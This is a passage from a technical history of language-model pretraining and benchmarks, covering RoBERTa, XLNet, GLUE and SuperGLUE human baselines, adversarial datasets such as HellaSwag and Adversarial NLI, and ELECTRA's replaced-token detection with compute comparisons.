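The second row is the most useful because it combines BERT's objective with Transformer-XL, XLNet's other main ingredient. Transformer-XL accounts for 3.3 of the 5.0 points between BERT-Base and the first XLNet on SQuAD 2.0, but only about a third of the gain on MNLI. The new objective seems to add one or two points on the three harder tasks and to have no clear effect on SST-2.

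### Facebook trains BERT again

RoBERTa, short for "robustly optimized BERT approach", began as a replication. In *RoBERTa*, researchers at Facebook AI and the University of Washington kept BERT's architecture and its task of predicting masked words, but varied the training choices that most papers treat as minor. Their plain copy of BERT-Base scored 78.3 F1 on the SQuAD 2.0 development set, compared with the 76.3 that Yang and colleagues had reported for the original. A different implementation therefore added 2.0 points, more than half the gain that had appeared to come from Transformer-XL.

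Facebook's researchers first changed the masking. Google had prepared the masks in advance, with ten versions of each sequence for 40 passes over the data, so BERT trained on each masked version four times. Facebook instead drew a new mask each time, a method called dynamic masking. At base size it made almost no difference. The SQuAD 2.0 score rose from 78.3 to 78.7 F1, while the MNLI score fell from 84.3% to 84.0%. The researchers kept dynamic masking mainly because it is convenient and should matter more in longer training.

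Facebook's researchers then removed next-sentence prediction and filled each input with continuous text up to 512 tokens. MNLI accuracy rose from 84.0% to 84.7%, and RACE accuracy from 64.2% to 64.8%. RACE accuracy reached 65.6% when every input came from a single document, but the final model didn't use this restriction because it made batch sizes vary. Devlin and colleagues at Google had found that removing next-sentence prediction hurt performance. Facebook's researchers suspected that the Google team had removed the objective but kept the paired inputs, half of which join two unrelated passages.

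RoBERTa's finding that models do as well without next-sentence prediction may not hold at every scale. In *Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models*, Aßenmacher, Schulze and Heumann (2021) trained small models on one shared collection of text. On the GLUE tasks they tried, masking with next-sentence prediction consistently beat masking alone.

Larger batches also gave mixed results. BERT-Base had trained for a million steps on batches of 256 sequences. Using batches of 2,000 for an eighth as many steps, which takes the same amount of computation, raised MNLI accuracy from 84.7% to 85.2%. With batches of 8,000, accuracy was 84.6%. The researchers chose 8,000 anyway because large batches are easier to divide among many processors.

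### More text and more steps

None of these changes made much difference to the base-sized model. The large gains came when the researchers combined them in a model the size of BERT-Large and trained it for longer. They also gathered 160 gigabytes of text: 16 from the books and Wikipedia used to train BERT, 76 from news articles on the web, 38 from OpenWebText, and 31 from Stories, a web collection selected to resemble the story-like style of Winograd schemas.

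The table adds the changes in stages. All scores are for development sets, with F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the rest.

| Model | Text | Sequences per step | Steps | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 13 GB | 256 | 1,000,000 | 90.9 | 81.8 | 86.6 | 93.7 | 70.4 |
| RoBERTa, BERT's text | 16 GB | 8,000 | 100,000 | 93.6 | 87.3 | 89.0 | 95.3 | 84.5 |
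| With more text | 160 GB | 8,000 | 100,000 | 94.0 | 87.7 | 89.3 | 95.6 | 82.7 |
| With longer training | 160 GB | 8,000 | 300,000 | 94.4 | 88.7 | 90.0 | 96.1 | 83.3 |
| With still longer training | 160 GB | 8,000 | 500,000 | 94.6 | 89.4 | 90.2 | 96.4 | 86.6 |
| XLNet, BERT's text | 13 GB | 256 | 1,000,000 | 94.0 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 94.4 | 81.2 |
| XLNet, all text | 126 GB | 2,000 | 500,000 | 94.5 | 88.8 | 89.8 | 95.6 | 83.8 |

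(The 13 and 16 gigabytes are the same two sources, cleaned differently.)

Two-thirds of RoBERTa's gain on MNLI, 2.4 of 3.6 points, came before the researchers added any text. Careful settings alone may not explain those 2.4 points, because the model in the first RoBERTa row also processed about ten times as many tokens as BERT, from the same text. It trained for a tenth as many steps, but its batches were so much larger that it processed more than three times as many sequences. It also used 512-token sequences throughout, while BERT used 128-token sequences for most of its training.

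Adding nine times as much new text then raised the MNLI score by only 0.3 points and lowered the RTE score. But the researchers never ran 500,000 steps on the small collection, so they could not tell how much of the later gain depended on the new text. They also noted that the new text was more varied as well as larger, and they didn't separate the effects of size and variety.

### An official lead of 0.1 points

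The official GLUE scores of 88.5 and 88.4 came from more elaborate systems than the ones in the table. Facebook's entry combined the predictions of five to seven fine-tuned models for each task. For RTE, STS-B and MRPC, the researchers started from a model already fine-tuned on MNLI, much as Phang and colleagues had done with BERT. XLNet's entry was also an ensemble, and its creators trained the network on GLUE's four largest datasets together.

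For QNLI, both teams also switched from judging each sentence alone to comparing the candidate sentences for each question and picking the one most likely to contain the answer, a much easier task. RoBERTa scored 98.9% this way on the test set, compared with 94.7% on the development set when it judged each sentence separately.

For WNLI, Facebook's researchers used the version of the data from SuperGLUE, which marks the pronoun. For "Ben lent Carl money because he was broke", they trained the model to give "Carl" a higher score than the other noun phrases in the sentence. This method could use only the examples with the right name filled in, so they discarded more than half of the training set. RoBERTa still reached 89.0% on the test set, while BERT's entry, which gave the same answer every time, scored 65.1%. That difference accounts for 2.7 of the 8.0 points between the two models' official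 GLUE scores.

RoBERTa led XLNet by only 0.1 points on GLUE, less than the effect of two answers on the WNLI task. XLNet scored 90.4 on WNLI, 1.4 points more than RoBERTa. That difference is two of the 146 test questions, and it adds about 0.15 points to a GLUE score. RoBERTa made up for it on other tasks, mainly RTE, but the overall gap was too small to show that one way of pretraining was better.

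RoBERTa's lead was clearer on other tests. It scored 83.2% on the RACE test set, compared with 81.7% for XLNet. On SQuAD 2.0, a single RoBERTa model reached 89.8 F1 without extra question-answering data, while XLNet reached 89.1 using an additional dataset.

### XLNet keeps a small lead on equal terms

Facebook's researchers concluded that BERT had been "significantly undertrained" and could match or beat every model published since. Their results support this. They also wrote that RoBERTa's success raised questions about how much architecture and objective matter compared with "more mundane details" such as the amount of data and training time. Their base-sized models are a better test of that question, because they used the same training text, number of steps and batch size as XLNet.

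XLNet still led by 1.1 to 1.6 points on each task. Facebook's best input format scored 84.7% on MNLI, 79.7 F1 on SQuAD 2.0 and 65.6% on RACE, while the two versions of XLNet reached up to 85.8%, 81.3 F1 and 66.7%. Better training had closed only part of the gap between BERT-Base's published scores and XLNet's.

The training objective may not account for all of that. When Yang and colleagues removed the memory that XLNet took from Transformer-XL, its RACE score fell to 65.6%, matching Facebook's model. On MNLI and SQuAD 2.0, XLNet without memory was still about half a point ahead. These differences are small and come from separate experiments, and XLNet's way of encoding distance could explain some of them. Predicting words in a random order probably helped a little, but much less than XLNet's launch results had suggested.

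The comparison is less even at the larger size. When both models were trained only on BERT's text, RoBERTa processed three times as many sequences as XLNet. RoBERTa scored higher on MNLI, SST-2 and RTE, while XLNet scored higher on both versions of SQuAD. Facebook's researchers conceded in a footnote that other methods might also improve with more tuning.

XLNet improved when Yang and colleagues retrained it with RoBERTa's settings, scoring 85.4% on the RACE test set, compared with RoBERTa's 83.2%. It also scored higher than RoBERTa on the MNLI development set (90.8% to 90.2%) and on most other tasks, but lower on RTE (85.9% to 86.6%). Even this comparison did not isolate the effect of XLNet's training objective, because the two models had trained on different text.

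### The same BERT, 2,100 times

Scores can also vary between runs of the same method, because fine-tuning starts with random weights in the output layer and goes through the training examples in a random order. A number called the seed determines both. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-Large 2,100 times on four GLUE tasks, changing only the seeds. For each of the three small tasks, they ran all 625 combinations of 25 sets of starting weights and 25 data orders.

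BERT's best run on CoLA scored 67.6 on the development set, compared with published scores of 60.6 for BERT, 63.6 for XLNet and 68.0 for RoBERTa. Its best run on RTE reached 77.3%, up from a published 70.4%, and its best on SST-2 reached 95.1%, up from 93.2%. The randomly initialized output layer holds only 2,048 of BERT's 340 million weights, but its starting values affected the results about as much as the order of the training data.

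Dodge and colleagues used the same examples to pick the best of 625 BERT runs and to score it, while RoBERTa's figure is the median of five runs. The best of many runs is always partly lucky, and RoBERTa would presumably also score higher with 625 attempts, so these figures don't show that BERT was almost as good as RoBERTa on CoLA. The experiment does show that a table can't be trusted if one team reports its best run and another a typical one.

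The standard deviation between runs was 6.9 points on RTE and 10.1 on CoLA, but only 0.3 on SST-2, which has far more training data. Some runs on the small tasks did only about as well as always giving the most common answer, which widened the spread. According to *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, one avoidable cause of this instability was the optimiser in BERT's code, which adjusts the model's weights.

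RTE scores would be unreliable even without the failed runs. With 277 questions and an accuracy of about 70%, the random selection of questions alone gives a standard error of 2.8 points. GLUE still gives RTE the same weight as MNLI, and much of the progress since BERT was on RTE.

### What a rank can show about the cause of a gain

First place on GLUE showed that a system answered the hidden test questions better than the others. It was very little help in identifying which part of the system was responsible, because teams changed the training text, training time, architecture, objective and fine-tuning all at once. People still treated it as evidence for a paper's main idea. The NeurIPS reviewer who had asked for a fairer comparison also cited XLNet's first places on several benchmarks as proof of its significance.

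*On the comparability of Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) proposes that any claim that one architecture beats another on a task should also state the amount, quality and subject area of the training text, and the length of training. The longer wording is clumsy, but RoBERTa shows why it is needed, since the same objective looked outdated after BERT's training and competitive after ten times as much.

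Nityasya, Wibowo and colleagues (2023), in *On “Scientific Debt” in NLP*, applied the same reasoning to BERT's lead over ELMo and GPT. They retrained models on all three objectives with the same Transformer architecture, the same text and similar tuning effort. Their ELMo used two Transformers that processed text in opposite directions, a design Devlin and colleagues had never trained. Averaged over the test sets of eight GLUE tasks, excluding WNLI, BERT scored 78.0, ELMo 76.8 and GPT 75.4. In the published results, ELMo had been 8.8 points behind BERT, so most of that gap came from ELMo's older network, smaller training text and lack of full fine-tuning.

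(GPT's average may be slightly too high. It includes 87.4% on MNLI, well above the 83.5% that two such models scored together, which looks like a misprint.)

The models' ranking even depended on when training stopped. Nityasya and colleagues combined the predictions of a left-to-right model and a right-to-left model. After a fifth of the training steps, this combination averaged 75.9 on the same eight tests, ahead of BERT's 74.8. They attributed the lead to the small share of tokens that BERT learns from.

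Controlled comparisons take a lot of computation. This one took as much as training BERT-Base ten times, and it could not have put anyone at the top of a leaderboard. Researchers who compare designs today do run controlled comparisons, and some also drop tests that are too noisy. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) excludes COPA, one of SuperGLUE's tasks, from its average. COPA has only 100 questions, so each score has a standard error of 4.8 points, and including it would have caused about two-thirds of the variance in an average over nine benchmarks.

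*Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained 64 models from scratch to compare architectures. Models of the same size and training time used the same text in the same order, with the same random seed and tokenization. The choice of text alone can matter more than most of the differences between XLNet and RoBERTa. The paper cites Nvidia results in which replacing an older collection of web text with a new one, at the same training budget, raised the average score on ten tasks by 3 or 7 points, depending on the older collection.

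## 2019: GLUE's human baseline is passed and SuperGLUE replaces it

GLUE appeared in April 2018, when the best system averaged 70.0. By early July 2019, XLNet had an official score of 88.4, 1.3 points above the estimated human score. GLUE's creators had already prepared a harder replacement, SuperGLUE, and had chosen its tasks partly by checking that BERT did badly on them. Other groups used models to select individual questions, or paid people to write questions that a particular model would get wrong.

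### Twenty practice examples and a majority vote

Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman of New York University measured the human score in *Human vs. Muppet*. They paid non-expert crowdworkers about $17 an hour. For each task, workers got short instructions and labelled 20 examples from the development set. They needed at least 65% right to continue, which was a low bar because they could look at the correct answers and change their own.

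Nangia and Bowman then drew 500 questions at random from each test set, or 145 for the tiny WNLI. They had five workers answer each question and took the majority answer, or the average rating for STS-B. The resulting human GLUE score was 87.1, compared with 80.5 for BERT and 83.9 for the best system in late May 2019.

The human baseline of 87.1 came from groups of five crowdworkers who were new to the tasks, and Nangia and Bowman called it conservative. Five linguistics PhD students had earlier scored 71.3 on CoLA, where the crowdworkers scored 66.4. On QQP, where the task is to identify duplicate questions, the crowdworkers scored 59.5 F1 and BERT scored 72.1. BERT could learn what counted as a duplicate from 364,000 labelled pairs, while the crowdworkers had only 20. Nangia and Bowman could not find short instructions that matched the labels.

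They also scored only the questions on which all five workers agreed. People averaged 93.7 on these and BERT 83.5, so the gap grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. This filter removes questions with unclear labels, but it also removes questions that people find hard, which inflates the human average.

Almost all of the original 6.6-point gap between people and BERT came from two tasks. People led by 30.8 points on WNLI and 23.5 on RTE, and because the GLUE score averages nine tasks, these leads added 6.0 points to the gap. The other seven tasks together added only about 0.6.

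### WNLI carries XLNet past the human score

In mid-2019, researchers found ways to create extra training examples for pronoun problems like those in WNLI, one of GLUE's tasks. XLNet scored 25.3 points higher on WNLI than BERT's entry, which gave every WNLI question the same answer, and this difference added 2.8 points to XLNet's GLUE score. Without it, XLNet would have scored 85.6 on GLUE, below the human baseline. The progress on WNLI was real, but the date on which a model passed the human baseline depended on a task with 146 test questions.

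Scores on GLUE's diagnostic set changed much less. Models scored 0.42 in July 2019, up from about 0.40 for BERT-Large but far below the human score of 0.80. Wang and colleagues found that models had improved on some kinds of sentence, such as double negatives, but did worse than chance on others. One of the hard kinds reverses the usual direction of entailment. "Someone ate apples" entails "someone ate fruit", but "nobody ate fruit" entails "nobody ate apples".

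### An open call with a filter

Wang and colleagues asked NLP researchers to propose tasks for SuperGLUE and received about 30 proposals. Each task needed public training data, a suitable licence, a fairly simple format and a reliable automatic metric, and it had to be one that most college-educated English speakers could do. Wang and colleagues then tested BERT and crowdworkers on the remaining candidates and dropped those that were too easy for BERT or too hard for people without long training.

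One dataset rejected for SuperGLUE, PAWS, asks whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing. BERT got 91.9% right and crowdworkers 84%. Another asks whether a search query is a well-formed question. People scored 88.4% on it and BERT 82.3%, a gap Wang and colleagues considered too small. Bowman and Dahl (2021) recalled in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that BERT's performance had ruled out the large majority of the proposed datasets. Less than a year after its release, BERT was clearly worse than crowdworkers on few existing datasets.

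SuperGLUE's eight tasks include two from GLUE: RTE, and the pronoun problems behind WNLI in a new format. In the new version of the pronoun problems, no sentence occurs in more than one of the training, development and test sets, so memorising the training set no longer leads to wrong answers. Under new rules, teams could submit at most six times a month, and a system could not share information between test questions. The second rule would have prohibited the method RoBERTa and XLNet used on GLUE's QNLI, which compared all the candidate sentences for a question.

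### Working out BERT's 69.0

In the table, BERT is BERT-Large fine-tuned separately on each task. BERT++ is the same network trained on a related dataset before fine-tuning on the task, as Phang and colleagues had done for GLUE. The related dataset is MNLI for BoolQ, CB and RTE, and SWAG for COPA. All scores are for the test sets, and where a task has two metrics, the table gives their average.

| Task | Material | Training examples | BERT | BERT++ | People |
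|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions from Google searches, with Wikipedia passages | 9,427 | 77.4 | 79.0 | 89.0 |
| CB | Clauses taken from news, fiction and conversations | 250 | 79.7 | 87.6 | 97.4 |
| COPA | Handwritten questions about cause and effect | 400 | 70.6 | 73.8 | 100.0 |
| MultiRC | Questions that need several sentences of a paragraph | 5,100 | 47.0 | 47.1 | 66.9 |
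| ReCoRD | News stories and a summary with a name missing | 101,000 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 91.5 |
| RTE | Pairs of texts, as in GLUE | 2,500 | 71.6 | 79.0 | 93.6 |
| WiC | Pairs of short texts that share a word | 6,000 | 69.5 | 69.5 | 80.0 |
| WSC | Sentences with an ambiguous pronoun | 554 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 100.0 |
| SuperGLUE score | | | 69.0 | 71.5 | 89.8 |

As in GLUE, every task counts equally. To get BERT's score, one first averages the two metrics on each of three tasks:

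- On CB, BERT has an F1 of 75.7 and an accuracy of 83.6, which average 79.65.
- On MultiRC, it has an F1 of 70.0 over all the proposed answers, but it marks every answer to a question correctly only 24.0% of the time. The average is 47.0.
- On ReCoRD, it has an F1 of 72.0 and an exact match of 71.3, which average 71.65.

The SuperGLUE score is then

$$\frac{77.4+79.65+70.6+47.0+71.65+71.6+69.5+64.3}{8}=\frac{551.7}{8}\approx 69.0$$

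BERT++ scored 18.3 points below people. On WSC, both versions of BERT did slightly worse than always giving the more common answer, which scores 65.1. The human scores for WiC, MultiRC, RTE and ReCoRD came from earlier papers. For the other tasks, Wang and colleagues used much the same method as Nangia and Bowman. They gave people up to 30 practice examples and, except on WSC, used only 100 test questions.

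Wang and colleagues believed the gaps between human and model scores on SuperGLUE would "be challenging to close," noting that people were perfect on WSC and COPA and scored in the mid-to-high 90s on other tasks. Models passed the overall human score of 89.8 in January 2021, less than two years later.

### SQuAD 2.0 adds questions without answers

SuperGLUE's tasks were chosen from existing datasets. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang had taken a different approach in June 2018, a few months before BERT, by paying people to write harder questions for SQuAD. In SQuAD 1.1 the paragraph always contains the answer, so a system can pick the phrase that looks most relevant without checking that it answers the question. Their paper, *Know What You Don't Know*, added 53,775 questions that the paragraphs do not answer.

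The crowdworkers had to write questions that fitted the paragraph's topic, and the paragraph had to contain something that looked like an answer. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales, without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" A system that looks for the name of a law will answer with the Bald Eagle Protection Act. Giving no answer scores 1, and giving any answer scores 0.

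The best system that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested, which used ELMo, reached 66.3 F1 on the SQuAD 2.0 test set, 23.2 points below humans. The same design was only 5.4 points below humans on SQuAD 1.1. A system that never answered would have scored 48.9 on SQuAD 2.0. About half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the decoy answers that the crowdworkers had planted.

People wrote the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, which made them harder for models. When Rajpurkar and colleagues generated such questions automatically, for example by swapping names and numbers, the best development score was at least 15.4 points higher. Even so, models soon passed the human score of 89.5 F1. BERT reached 83.1 before the end of 2018, and RoBERTa reached 89.8 in July 2019.

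### How adversarial filtering made SWAG

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) has 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video, and a computer wrote the wrong answers. One question begins with a woman taking a seat at a piano on stage. The right ending, from the video's caption, is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". In one of the three wrong endings, she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll.

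Earlier researchers had found that people who write wrong answers leave clues in their style, such as favourite words or a typical length. Machine-written endings have clues of their own. Zellers and colleagues tried to remove them with a procedure they called adversarial filtering:

1. An LSTM language model writes 1,023 different endings for each caption. Nine of them start out as the caption's wrong answers.
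2. The procedure splits the captions at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. A classifier learns from the training part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
4. For each caption in the test part, the procedure finds wrong endings that the classifier easily recognises as such. It replaces up to two of them with unused endings that the classifier rates as more realistic.
5. The procedure makes a new random split, trains the classifier again and repeats the replacement, until the classifier does little better than chance.
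6. Crowdworkers check what is left, and endings that are gibberish or better than the real one drop out.

Each round uses a new split so that every caption is eventually tested on a classifier that did not train on it. The final questions should therefore be hard for that kind of classifier however they are divided into training and test sets, but not necessarily for others. Zellers and colleagues combined four simple models that classified captions by stylistic features such as length and common words.

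SWAG came out in August 2018. The best ELMo-based system scored 59.2% on its test set, and five people voting together scored 88%. That October, BERT-Large scored 86.3%.

### HellaSwag repeats the procedure with BERT as the filter

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, found that BERT had done well on SWAG mostly by recognising machine-written text. When they removed the context and left only the four endings, BERT's development accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, BERT still got 60.4%, more than the ELMo-based system had managed with the complete question.

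The LSTM's endings were the main cause. When Zellers and colleagues reran the filtering with BERT-Large as the classifier, its accuracy never fell below about 75% on endings from the same LSTM, but it fell below 30% on endings generated by GPT.

For HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues therefore used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT-Large to filter them. They also added how-to articles from the site WikiHow. Longer endings give GPT more chances to make mistakes that people notice, but BERT also detects more of those mistakes, so they chose two-sentence endings for these articles. Crowdworkers then reviewed the questions and replaced wrong endings that sounded realistic.

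BERT-Large scored 47.3% on HellaSwag's 10,000 test questions, where people scored 95.6% and guessing gets 25%. A BERT-Large trained on SWAG scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag's development set, although the task in both datasets is to choose what happens next. This is good evidence that it had learned SWAG's peculiarities and not much about everyday events.

Zellers and colleagues concluded from these results that a benchmark "cannot be static" and should evolve along with the models. They proposed that when a model solves HellaSwag, researchers should build a new version with the best writer and filter available at the time. They would consider the task itself solved only when nobody could build a version that was still hard for models and easy for people.

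The HellaSwag paper also extrapolated from the accuracy and training time of existing models to estimate that reaching the human score would take a billion hours on one graphics processor, or more than 100,000 years, assuming no better algorithms or hardware. That assumption proved wrong, and models have since come close to the human score. But Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, found that models could answer many HellaSwag questions without the context, as they had with SWAG. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 32 billion weights, got about 92% of the development questions right with the context and about 70% without it. Across the models they tested, about 68% of answers stayed the same when they removed the context or replaced it with filler text.

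Chizhov and colleagues had another language model check all 10,042 HellaSwag development questions, and it flagged clearly implausible wrong endings in 85.1% of them. In one such ending, the recommended car seats are "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl." BERT could mistake text like this for the right ending in 2019, but newer models can rule it out without using the context. HellaSwag is still widely used, though, and the later versions that Zellers and colleagues had in mind did not replace it.

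### Adversarial NLI puts people in the loop

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used people to search for a model's mistakes, where *HellaSwag* had used a program. A crowdworker got a short passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and had to write a sentence that fitted the label but that the model would get wrong. The worker saw the model's prediction immediately and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other workers then checked that the label was right.

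In one example, the passage describes a goose running onto a rugby field and the crowd chanting its name. The worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model classified it as neither entailed nor contradicted.

After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on data that included the new examples, and workers then tried to fool it. The development and test sets contain only verified mistakes. The table gives the share of all examples that were verified mistakes, the average number of tries per passage, and the test accuracy of models later trained on all three rounds.

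| Round | Model to fool | Verified mistakes | Tries | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-Large | 18.3% | 3.4 | 57.4 | 73.8 | 67.6 |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models | 8.1% | 6.4 | 48.3 | 48.9 | 50.7 |
| 3 | RoBERTa models with more training | 8.6% | 6.4 | 43.5 | 44.4 | 48.3 |

Workers needed almost twice as many tries to fool the models in the later rounds. The error rate rose slightly in round 3 because of new kinds of text, such as fiction and news. On Wikipedia passages, the source used in the earlier rounds, it fell to 6.9%. Yet the same RoBERTa model that scored 91% on MNLI scored below 50% on the last two rounds. Nie and colleagues hoped that more rounds would make the dataset a "moving post" for models instead of a fixed test that would soon saturate.

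*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned this method into a public website, launched with four tasks: entailment, question answering, sentiment and hate speech. Anyone could try to fool the current model, and other people checked the successful attempts. In the rounds collected by then, between 33% and 44% of the examples on each task were verified model mistakes. Kiela and colleagues proposed this rate as a measure of progress, because it should fall as models improve. The rate also depends on the writers' skill, so it is hard to compare across tasks or groups of writers.

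*Dynatask* (2022) later extended the platform so that other researchers could set up their own tasks.

### Different errors can look like fewer errors

Bowman, who had worked on GLUE and SuperGLUE, and George Dahl of Google argued that selecting questions that current models get wrong makes a poor benchmark, because such a test rewards models for being "different without being better".

Suppose model A gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and those 100 become the test. Model B also gets 100 of the 1,000 wrong, but only 20 are the same. Both models are right 90% of the time on the original questions, but A scores 0% on the new test and B scores 80%, because the test leaves out the 80 questions that only B gets wrong. A team could exploit this by avoiding the text that model A trained on, so that its own model would make different mistakes.

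The Adversarial NLI results weakly suggest that a model is at a disadvantage on examples written to fool it. RoBERTa scored higher than XLNet on the ordinary entailment sets, by 91.0% to 89.6% on the main MNLI development set, and in round 1, which targeted BERT. XLNet scored higher in rounds 2 and 3, which targeted RoBERTa. The differences are only two to four points, though, and BERT did no better than RoBERTa in those rounds. HellaSwag is evidence against a large effect, since BERT-Large scored higher than every other model tested even though it had been used to filter the examples.

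Bowman and Dahl also objected that filtering removes skills from a test. If the current model handles negation well, few questions about negation remain, and a later model that handles it badly may not lose points.

Kiela and colleagues accepted part of this. They recommended using several different models as the target and testing new systems on every earlier round as well as on ordinary test sets. They admitted they could not account for models that did not yet exist.

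In a 2020 talk, *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models*, Bowman doubted that anyone could soon build another GLUE-style benchmark. He and Dahl later proposed that designers keep ordinary test sets but make them more varied, with more reliable labels, extra tests for social bias, and either harder questions or far more of them. An improvement from 80% to 81% removes a twentieth of a model's errors, and a few thousand questions are usually enough to detect it. An improvement from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many questions. Bowman and Dahl estimated that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost more than a million dollars, while public estimates for training GPT-3 were above ten million.

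## 2020 to 2021: ELECTRA and DeBERTa

BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa learn to predict only about 15% of the tokens in their training text. In March 2020, researchers at Stanford University and Google released ELECTRA, which learns from every token. It matched RoBERTa's average on GLUE's development sets with less than a quarter of the computation. Microsoft's DeBERTa, also from 2020, kept BERT's task of predicting hidden words but changed how the network uses word positions. In 2021, DeBERTaV3 combined ELECTRA's training method with DeBERTa's use of word positions.

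### ELECTRA detects replaced words

In *ELECTRA*, Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained two Transformer encoders together. The generator, a small masked language model, guesses hidden words. The discriminator receives the text with those guesses filled in and labels every token as original or replaced, a task called replaced token detection. Clark and colleagues discarded the generator after pretraining, so people fine-tune the discriminator.

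Take their example, "the chef cooked the meal". One training step goes like this:

1. The procedure hides the first "the" and "cooked", which leaves "MASK chef MASK the meal".
2. The generator gives every word in the vocabulary a probability at each of the two positions, and the procedure draws one word at random for each. Suppose it draws "the" and "ate".
3. The discriminator receives "the chef ate the meal" and gives each of the five words a probability of being original.
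4. The correct label is "replaced" for "ate" and "original" for the rest. The first "the" counts as original because the generator happened to guess right.

ELECTRA's discriminator learns from all five words of this sentence, while BERT would learn from two. The discriminator's input also contains no mask tokens, which appear in BERT's pretraining but not in real tasks.

The generator's loss, $L_G$, is the same as BERT's, except that it adds up the terms for the hidden words instead of averaging them.

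If $D_i$ is the discriminator's probability that token $i$ is original, its loss is

$$L_D=-\sum_{i\ \text{original}}\log D_i-\sum_{i\ \text{replaced}}\log(1-D_i)$$

If the generator gave the true words "the" and "cooked" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, its loss is 0.22 + 2.30, or about 2.53. If the discriminator gave each of the four original words a 0.9 probability of being original and gave "ate" 0.4, its loss is 4 × 0.105 + 0.511, or about 0.93. Training minimises $L_G+\lambda L_D$, with $\lambda$ set to 50. The large weight makes up for the discriminator's smaller losses, since choosing between two labels is much easier than choosing among 30,000 tokens.

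### Why ELECTRA is not a GAN

ELECTRA resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), a method best known for producing images. A GAN also has a generator that makes fakes and a discriminator that tries to detect them, but it trains the generator to fool the discriminator. ELECTRA trains its generator only to predict the hidden words, with no reward for the discriminator's mistakes. Unlike ELECTRA's, a GAN's generator takes random noise as input, and all its output counts as fake, even if it is perfect.

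Training a text generator to fool the discriminator would be hard, because it requires calculating how a tiny change in the generator's weights would change the discriminator's output. This works for images because a pixel can get slightly brighter. But a sampled word is either "ate" or "cooked", with nothing in between, so the calculation cannot be carried through the sampling step.

Clark and colleagues got around this with reinforcement learning, rewarding the generator for replacements that fooled the discriminator. This generator predicted 58% of hidden words correctly, compared with 65% for the ordinary one, and it put most of its probability on a single word, so its replacements had little variety. The discriminator trained with it still beat BERT but did worse than ordinary ELECTRA.

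ELECTRA's discriminators performed best with generators a quarter to half their size. Clark and colleagues suspected that a stronger generator made the replacements too hard to detect. A small generator also saves compute, since one as large as the discriminator would roughly double the compute per training step.

### Training computation grows 1,200-fold from ELMo to XLNet

Clark and colleagues compared the models' efficiency by counting the arithmetic operations used to pretrain each one. The scores below are development-set averages over the eight GLUE tasks other than WNLI. Clark and colleagues trained the second BERT-Large themselves, for longer than Google's original and on the text used to train XLNet.

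| Model | Weights | Training operations | GLUE development average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 96 million | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 71.2 |
| GPT | 117 million | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 78.8 |
| BERT-Small | 14 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 75.1 |
| ELECTRA-Small | 14 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 79.9 |
| BERT-Base | 110 million | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ | 82.2 |
| ELECTRA-Base | 110 million | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ | 85.1 |
| BERT-Large | 335 million | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 84.0 |
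| BERT-Large, retrained | 335 million | 7.1 × 10²⁰ | 87.2 |
| ELECTRA-Large, 400,000 steps | 335 million | 7.1 × 10²⁰ | 89.0 |
| ELECTRA-Large, 1.75 million steps | 335 million | 3.1 × 10²¹ | 89.5 |
| RoBERTa | 356 million | 3.2 × 10²¹ | 88.9 |
| XLNet | 360 million | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 89.2 |

XLNet took about 1,200 times as much computation as ELMo, which had come out less than a year and a half earlier. Additional computation was bringing smaller gains in score. GPT took 12 times as much computation as ELMo and scored 7.6 points higher, while XLNet took about 20 times as much as the original BERT-Large and scored about 5 points higher.

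Training compute kept growing after XLNet. ALBERT, a Google model that uses the same weights in every layer, has fewer weights than BERT-Large but took 3.1 × 10²² operations to train, eight times as many as XLNet. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how much compute a model takes to train.

The counts are estimates that treat an exponential as one operation, like an addition, and assume that computing the gradients takes as many operations as running the network. Clark and colleagues argued that such details matter little because most of the computation is matrix multiplication.

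### Equal computation, different scores

The pairs of small and base-sized models in the table are close to a controlled experiment. Clark and colleagues trained BERT-Small and ELECTRA-Small with the same settings on the same text. Each training step takes more computation for ELECTRA because of its generator, so they gave BERT-Small 50% more steps to compensate. ELECTRA-Small still scored 4.8 points higher. It trained for four days on one GPU, and after 12 hours it had reached 76.0, above BERT-Small's final score.

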